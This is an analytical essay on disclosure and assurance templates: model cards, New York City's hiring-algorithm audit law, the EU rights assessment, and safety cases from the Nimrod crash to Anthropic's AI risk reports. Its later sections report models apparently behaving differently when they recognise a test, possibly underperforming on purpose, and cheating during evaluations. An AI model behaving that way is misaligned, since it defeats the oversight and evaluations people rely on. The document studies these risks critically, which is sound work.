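*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36. The researchers applied the same indicators to every developer, so different questions can't explain the 81-point gap. The type of customer may explain part of it, because companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open.

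Companies disclosed least about their models' training data, computing power, use and effects. Unlike the typical Hugging Face developer, they tended to publish tests of abilities and risks. But they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

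OpenAI withheld almost everything that Anthropic withheld. There were only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not: rewards for people who report flaws, and policies on keeping and deleting data.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, added companies and had to collect the information on six companies themselves. But several companies did become less open, including some that stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before.

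### Two models with the same score

A complete and accurate answer can also hide failures if it takes the wrong form. Cards commonly give the share of test questions a model answered correctly, often on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

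The best five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Two models with the same single-try score can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose a test has 25 families of four questions, and two models try every question four times. Each model gets 12 of its 400 answers wrong, so both score 97%. The first model's errors all fall in one family, so it is fully consistent on 24 of the 25 families, or 96%. The second model's errors fall in 12 different families, so it is fully consistent on only 13, or 52%. A buyer who sees only the 97% score cannot tell them apart, although the first model's weakness is much easier to work around.

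The original template has a prompt about variation, and Mitchell and colleagues give an average of five runs as one way to answer it. An average wouldn't distinguish the two models here, because both average 97%. The card would need to report the share of tasks a model gets right on every run.

Kelly and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate how often leading models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Each question was also a single request, whereas occasional errors have more chances to do damage in a long job with many steps.

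*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out a related weakness in Anthropic's November card. In 43% of one set of behavioural tests, researchers found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Readers therefore know that the other safety results may be unreliable, but not by how much or in which direction.

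### What an empty section is good for

Liang and colleagues could report that 17% of model cards discussed limitations because the template gave developers an agreed place to put them. In a freely written description, a missing paragraph about risks is easy to overlook. Standard headings also let a buyer compare two cards, provided both developers ran similar tests.

Asking directly can also bring out new information. For the first transparency index, in 2023, researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Every company assessed in both years published something new, and the new information covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the first index had also attracted press coverage and some of the companies were different.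 Some answers were also easy to give, such as confirming that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

An empty section puts pressure on a developer only if someone cares that it is empty. Hugging Face does not set standard requirements for a card's contents, so developers could publish more than 50,000 cards with the template's instructions in place of answers. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 one. Readers can at least see this change because the researchers had asked for the figures before.

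## Audit templates: New York City's hiring algorithm law

Developers on Hugging Face can leave any section of a model card empty, but employers in New York City must meet audit requirements before they use software to screen job applicants. Under *Local Law 144* (New York City Council, 2021), an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must have published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

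### Which tools count

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in screening people for jobs or promotions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

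For example, two banks might use the same program to score CVs. One bases its decisions 40% on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and references 35% each. Only the first bank needs an audit, although the program scores applicants the same way at both.

The rules also cover only tools in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. A cut-off typed in by a manager, such as "reject everyone over 55", probably falls outside this definition. Such cut-offs may be a problem. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a lawsuit in which the federal government alleged that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

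### What the auditor calculates

An auditor normally starts with records of how the tool has treated real applicants. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people the tool moved forward by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. The next step is to calculate an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The auditor calculates this ratio for each of the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

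Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

The employer must then post a summary on its website, giving:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group;
- the number of people whose sex or race was unknown;
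- the date the employer began using the tool.

The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool at least ten business days before doing so. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

These fines are for missing audits and notices, not for bad results. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, the law does not require any particular action after an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One sample audit in the city's rules covers a tool that scores "culture fit". In that example, 25% of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result,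 keep using the tool, and comply fully with Local Law 144.

### A biased tool with good ratios

Suppose a company's screening tool selects 410 of 1,000 applicants for interviews. Some groups in the table overlap because an applicant can be both disabled and over 50.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required in the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 210 | 42% | 1.00 | Yes |
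| Women | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.95 | Yes |
| White | 500 | 215 | 43% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Hispanic | 250 | 100 | 40% | 0.93 | Yes |
| Black | 250 | 95 | 38% | 0.88 | Yes |
| Under 50 | 800 | 390 | 49% | 1.00 | No |
| 50 and over | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.21 | No |
| Not disabled | 900 | 402 | 45% | 1.00 | No |
| Disabled | 100 | 8 | 8% | 0.18 | No |

The ratios for combinations of sex and race can also look acceptable. If the tool selected 110 of 250 white men and 46 of 125 Black women, the highest and lowest rates of any combination, the lowest ratio would be 0.84. The published audit would therefore show no ratio below 0.8, even though the tool rejected 90% of older applicants and 92% of disabled ones.

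The age bias stays hidden because a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women are 50 or over. The tool selects 50% of the younger men and 10% of the older ones, so the rate for all men is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It selects 47.5% of the younger women and 10% of the older ones, so the rate for all women is 0.8 × 47.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 40%. Rejecting older people lowers both rates by a similar amount, so the ratio between them barely changes. An audit by sex and race would reveal the problem only if older applicants were concentrated in particular groups.

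### What the template leaves out

The table compares five possible failures with the text of the law and its rules.

| Possible failure | What the law and rules require |
|---|---|
| The tool rejects older applicants | No calculation by age |
| The tool rejects disabled applicants | No calculation by disability, though notices must explain how to request any accommodation that other laws provide |
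| The tool's scores don't predict job performance | Employers must name the qualifications or characteristics it assesses, but need not show that it measures them well |
| Recruitment software overlooks people before they apply | Nothing, because the rules protect only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion |
| Transcription software garbles an applicant's recorded interview | No audit of the transcription software, which the rules exclude |

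The law describes sex and race as a minimum, so auditors can add age or disability. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and almost all covered only the required groups. This is good evidence for the weak thesis that questions influence what organisations record, but it doesn't show that auditors would have found bias against other groups.

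Commercial pressure helped create these gaps, as it may have with California's incident form. Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues' study of the rule-making process, which found that industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy.

A tool that scored people at random would give every group the same chance of a high score, so it would tend to get excellent impact ratios if enough people applied. Because the audit leaves out job performance, it would not show that the scores were meaningless. Real tools can be nearly as uninformative. Consumer Reports mentions a journalist who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competence.

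An impact ratio can also make a fair tool look biased. One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that relying only on impact ratios equates bias with differences between groups. If one group of applicants has more of the relevant experience, a fair tool could have a low ratio. Distinguishing it from a biased tool requires some information about who could do the job.

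### When the ratio itself misleads

Even for sex and race, the required ratio can poorly reflect how an employer uses a tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women receive scores, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the company interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is one ninth of men's. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers choose their own cut-offs.

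Missing data are another problem. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and the rules forbid auditors to guess these details. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for each group:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

In the city's other example audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, but the audit left out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.51.

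Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios they examined could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the same specimen audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants. An auditor could omit that ratio, although the summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate. The exclusion is sensible because one or two decisions can greatly change the rate for 17 people, but it means that the smallest groups get the least scrutiny. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

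Some audits barely involved the tool's real decisions. The rules let auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records, and set no standards for how that data is produced. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number function to invent applicants' scores. An employer may also rely on data pooled from many companies, which can hide what happened to its own applicants.

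### Employers decide whether the law applies

The scope limit probably hides more than any flaw in the calculation does. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision, and does not have to tell the city its conclusion.

Wright and colleagues tested how much an applicant could learn under this arrangement. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and inviting employers to correct them, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

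An outsider can't conclude that about 95% of those 267 employers were breaking the law, and Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to explain why. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have a bad audit it prefers not to publish. An applicant can't tell which of these is the case.

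Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which suggests the law can change behaviour without producing an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of lower-paid workers may behave differently.

The published audits also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues, who ran a companion study, that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began searching. Employers have a good reason to withhold low ratios, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination, and such a case may cost far more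 than the city's fines.

Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8, so this result conflicts less with the earlier one than it appears to. Still, it shows that many employers publish unflattering numbers.

Auditors' accounts of unpublished reports, if accurate, are evidence against the strong thesis that questions determine which risks organisations notice and record. In these accounts, the auditors asked the required questions and found the disparity, but their clients kept it from the public. A rule requiring auditors to send every report directly to the city might have prevented this, but better questions about bias would not have.

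### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) both summarise it. Both come from firms that advise employers on complying with the law and so have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the two accounts agree.

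The state auditors interviewed officials, examined complaint records and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. Three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and if real complaints failed to get through at the same rate, it would have received only one in four.

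The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems, compared with the department's one, including doubts about data, methods and the independence of the companies' auditors. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own "Enforcement Workbook", a formal set of questions for such reviews.

Timko and Schmidt explain that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so this check couldn't reveal a company that had wrongly decided it was exempt. The department told the state that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had looked mainly where it was unlikely to find any.

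The department blamed limited resources, which is a plausible alternative explanation for why it didn't notice more. It fully accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

The department's attitude may since have changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. However, a more active department would still enforce the same definition of a covered tool.

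The city has a similar problem with its own software. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools, but readers can tell little from that number about how many the agencies left out.

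### The case for a narrow audit

A narrow calculation has the advantage of being easier for other people to check than a page of prose about fairness. The rules require auditors to divide by the highest rate, so a correctly calculated impact ratio can't exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, so those auditors had evidently compared groups in some other way.

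A fixed calculation is also easier to repeat. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that automates the audit. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing tools, and want future laws to cover more groups and use better data. But their program shows that the current requirements are specific enough for a computer to follow.

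Employers pay their auditors, and a broad duty would give those auditors more room to be generous. This is already a problem in the parts of Local Law 144 that require judgment. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

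These are good reasons to ask for numbers, but not for asking only about sex and race. An auditor could use the same formula to calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 50. Getting the data would be harder, especially for disability, because many applicants would not want to disclose it and the category covers many different conditions. An employer could also compare the tool's scores with later performance reviews, though only for the people it hired. A wider audit could therefore still rely on numbers, but it might miss some failures.

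The narrow audit's main advantage is also still largely theoretical. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

### A broader European template

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes the opposite approach with its fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk AI systems, an organisation must describe how it will use them, how often and for how long. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms they might suffer, and explain how it will arrange human oversight and respond if those harms occur.

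A public hospital that wanted to use the hiring tool from the earlier example would have a place on the form to record the tool's bias against older and disabled applicants. But someone would first have to think of that bias, because the Act doesn't require a calculation that would reveal it. The hospital could also write "Older applicants may be at a disadvantage" whether the tool rejected 20% of them or 90%.

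The European assessment is also limited in scope, applying mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some uses in credit and insurance. A private retailer could use the same hiring tool without completing the assessment, although the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and imposes other duties on their users.

The duty had not taken effect by late 2026, so how organisations will complete the form is still unknown. Many model cards have blank risk sections, which gives some reason for pessimism. One practical advantage of the European form is that organisations must notify a regulator of the results. New York has no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the ones they studied.

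## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and advanced AI

A hospital filling in the European assessment can name a danger without giving any reason to believe it is under control, but a safety case must give that reason. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, so in the slides *Safety Cases* (2011), the engineer Tim Kelly wants developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evidence.

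### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run small delivery robots on the pavements of a university campus. Its safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not injure anyone by running into them |
| Argument | It sees people three metres away and can stop within one metre. If it fails to see somebody, a pressure-sensitive bumper cuts the motor |
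| Evidence | It saw the person in all 2,000 test approaches, and stopped within 0.8 metres in all 50 braking tests |
| Assumption | The people and pavements on campus resemble those in the tests |

The table shows that the argument relies on the bumper, but the company has no evidence that the bumper works. This matters more than the perfect test results suggest. If the robot misses people with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% as long as p is below roughly 3/n, so 2,000 successes in 2,000 trials are compatible with a miss rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, a robot that meets 500 people a day would miss about three every four days.

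The assumption may be even weaker than that. If all the test subjects were adults walking in daylight, the company has learned little about a toddler sitting on the kerb at dusk, and another 2,000 trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide that uses the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence. An appendix to the guide covers the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

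### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review for the government, published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. A training company has reposted the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

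Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger had built up in three stages, as the manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the later changes, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the original military inquiry.

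Military rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every aircraft. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

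BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and, Haddon-Cave found, deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The Nimrod team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed it off without reading any of them. The Nimrod team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

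H73 had its own entry on the list, so the Nimrod case doesn't fit well with the strong thesis that questions determine what organisations record. BAE Systems didn't answer the question about H73, and the Nimrod team later answered it wrongly. A narrower version of the thesis fits better. At the handover, people were in effect asking whether BAE Systems had finished, when they should have asked which hazards were still open.

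The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" also relied on the wrong record. Nimrods had flown for about 30 years when work on the safety case began, but had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 of those years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* mentions a related point from the review, that somebody looking only at past accidents on the day before the Challenger disaster could have considered the shuttle safe.

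Financial pressure is a competing explanation, and Haddon-Cave gave it considerable weight. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the organisation supporting the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Delays to a replacement aircraft also kept XV230 flying after its planned retirement. Financial pressure may well explain why the Nimrod team gave the project to a fairly junior person without proper supervision. It is a weaker explanation for why an adviser signed off reports without opening them, since the ministry had already paid for the reports.

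### Confidence without knowledge

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of safety.

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander describe the result as "probative blindness". By this Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, mean a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its power to find real problems justifies. A small calculation makes the idea more exact. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that a part is safe, safe parts pass inspection 99% of the time, and a fraction q of dangerous parts also pass. After a pass, the engineer's confidence should be:

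P(safe | pass) = (0.95 × 0.99) ÷ (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × q)

The certificate doesn't show what share of dangerous parts the inspection passes. If the inspection passes 90% of them, a pass should raise the engineer's confidence from 95% to only 95.4%, compared with 99.5% if it passes 10%.

For example, four organisations approved the Boeing 787's batteries, but much of their confidence came from one test. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, documented a single test in which it drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The test used an early version of the battery and did not reach the battery's maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the battery system, relied on GS Yuasa's conclusion. Boeing reviewed Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. In January 2013, within the fleet's first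 52,000 flight hours, batteries on two aircraft overheated, one of them in flight.

In another of Rae and Alexander's cases, a risk exercise left officials less aware of a danger than before. Installers in an Australian home insulation programme were fixing foil insulation with metal staples, which could electrocute them. Industry representatives raised this risk at a meeting in February 2009. After several workshops with outside consultants, officials produced a risk register that left out workplace safety. Two installers were later electrocuted while stapling foil insulation.

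However, Rae and Alexander apply the term to two different problems. GS Yuasa's test was poorly suited to finding the fault. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, a pressure test did indicate that a cement seal was leaking, but the crew explained the reading away as a "bladder effect". A better test would address the first problem but not the second. The crew needed to agree beforehand what result would count as a failure.

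They also identify blindness partly by the fact that nobody's beliefs changed, but beliefs would also stay the same after an excellent test of a system that everyone correctly thought was safe. They avoid this difficulty by studying only disasters, where a problem certainly existed, so they can't estimate how common probative blindness is. They call their explanations cautious hypotheses. Two seem especially relevant to companies about to release a product: people are more prone to probative blindness when they already believe the system is safe, and when fixing a fault would be costly.

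### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage people to look for danger. He also wanted them to be much shorter. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists "succinct" and "document-lite" among the principles he proposed. Rae and Alexander think he underestimated the confusion a new name would cause, but agree that the wording affects what people look for.

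Engineers have also developed a more specific remedy, which is to list "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish three kinds. For the delivery robot, they could be:

- a reason to doubt the claim, such as a report that the same robot knocked somebody over on another campus;
- a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a tester who restarted the log whenever the robot missed a person;
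- a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim, such as braking tests on dry ground when the campus is covered in wet leaves every autumn.

The safety case's author then has to rule out each defeater or admit that it remains.

Direct evidence that this works is scarce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver, which also makes it hard to measure what defeaters add. A psychology experiment offers some indirect support. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with firm views on the death penalty to judge studies of its effects. Asking people whether they would have judged the same study as highly if its results had gone the other way made their judgments less biased, but telling them to be fair did not.

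But people can only list the defeaters they think of, so the list can be missing some, just as the students' fault trees were missing branches.

Another common reply to Leveson is that an independent person should challenge the argument. The Nimrod and the 787 both had independent reviewers, so independent review is not enough on its own. Some of the best recent evidence on whether outside reviewers can improve a safety argument comes from AI.

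### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Since 2025 Anthropic has published reports that work much like safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long.

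One of the simplest arguments a developer can use is that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Joshua Clymer and colleagues call this an "inability" argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). It has three premises:

1. A model would need a certain ability to cause a certain kind of catastrophe.
2. Tests would reveal the ability if the model had it.
3. The model failed the tests.

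If all three are true, the model cannot cause that kind of catastrophe, even if it is misaligned or its users mean harm. This makes the argument attractive, because abilities are easier to test than intentions. But developers usually have evidence mainly for the third premise, and the first two are presuppositions about whether the tests address the right questions.

The second premise can fail because testers try too few times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous step on each attempt. A tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁰), while a criminal who makes 500 has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

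A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI to review the model's reasoning during the tests. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, though the review also detected many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such oversight questions are useful because they concern the assumptions behind the tests, but their weakness is that the company being evaluated supplies the answers. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, then lists the possibility that they do as the first limitation, much as an engineer would list a defeater.

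The third premise stops being true as models improve. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have "saturated", meaning models now score too highly for the tests to measure further progress. A critic quoted in *wunan's Shortform* had similarly argued, in response to one of the company's system cards, that such tests provide very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

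When a model has a dangerous ability, a developer can argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, but this argument also rests on assumptions. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Somebody had to ask whether the classifiers were switched on everywhere, because testing how well they recognised dangerous requests could not have revealed the gap. Anthropic had not noticed it when it published its February 2026 risk report, and it later revised that report's risk assessment for the worse.

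Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to publish. A developer that kept such mistakes to itself would look safer than one that disclosed them.

The first premise, that developers have picked the relevant abilities, is the hardest to test. Anthropic at least states a version of it openly. The seventh of eight numbered claims in the August report's argument about misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that the company has thought of the important ways a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic gives this claim about two pages and the claim about hidden abilities about nine. Page count is only a rough guide to effort, but the imbalance is understandable, since no test can show that a list of dangers is complete.

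Anthropic also cites experience with its earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. That experience is relevant, as the Nimrod's was, but in both cases part of the record comes from a different version of the aircraft or model.

### Full automation or faster research

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Such automation could make AI progress too fast for people to control. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The review cites earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. It adds that the argument leaves out the possibility that AI could substantially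 speed up research before fully automating it.

The question "Could the model automate AI research completely?" hides a risk because the answer is "no" both for a model that adds nothing and for one that lets researchers work twice as fast. METR's review also shows that a careful outsider can influence a developer, since it prompted Anthropic to plan changes to its report. METR updated the review to take those changes into account.

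By August, Anthropic had revised its threshold for this risk and was reporting on acceleration directly. Its public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

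METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public report had therefore understated the acceleration, even though its statement may have been literally true. Readers could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether the speed-up was 1.1 or 1.97, and so whether the threshold was far away or almost reached.

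METR published its own measurement at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

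| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. With ranges this wide, a yes-or-no question about whether progress has doubled is a poor way to describe what is known, though a company may still need one to decide when to act.

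Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the risk under review. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

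### Who chooses the reviewer's questions

In its early reviews, METR mostly examined arguments that Anthropic had already written. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's claim that sabotage risk from two models was very low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was broader, covering AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

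The terms of these projects have varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under some of the tightest terms.

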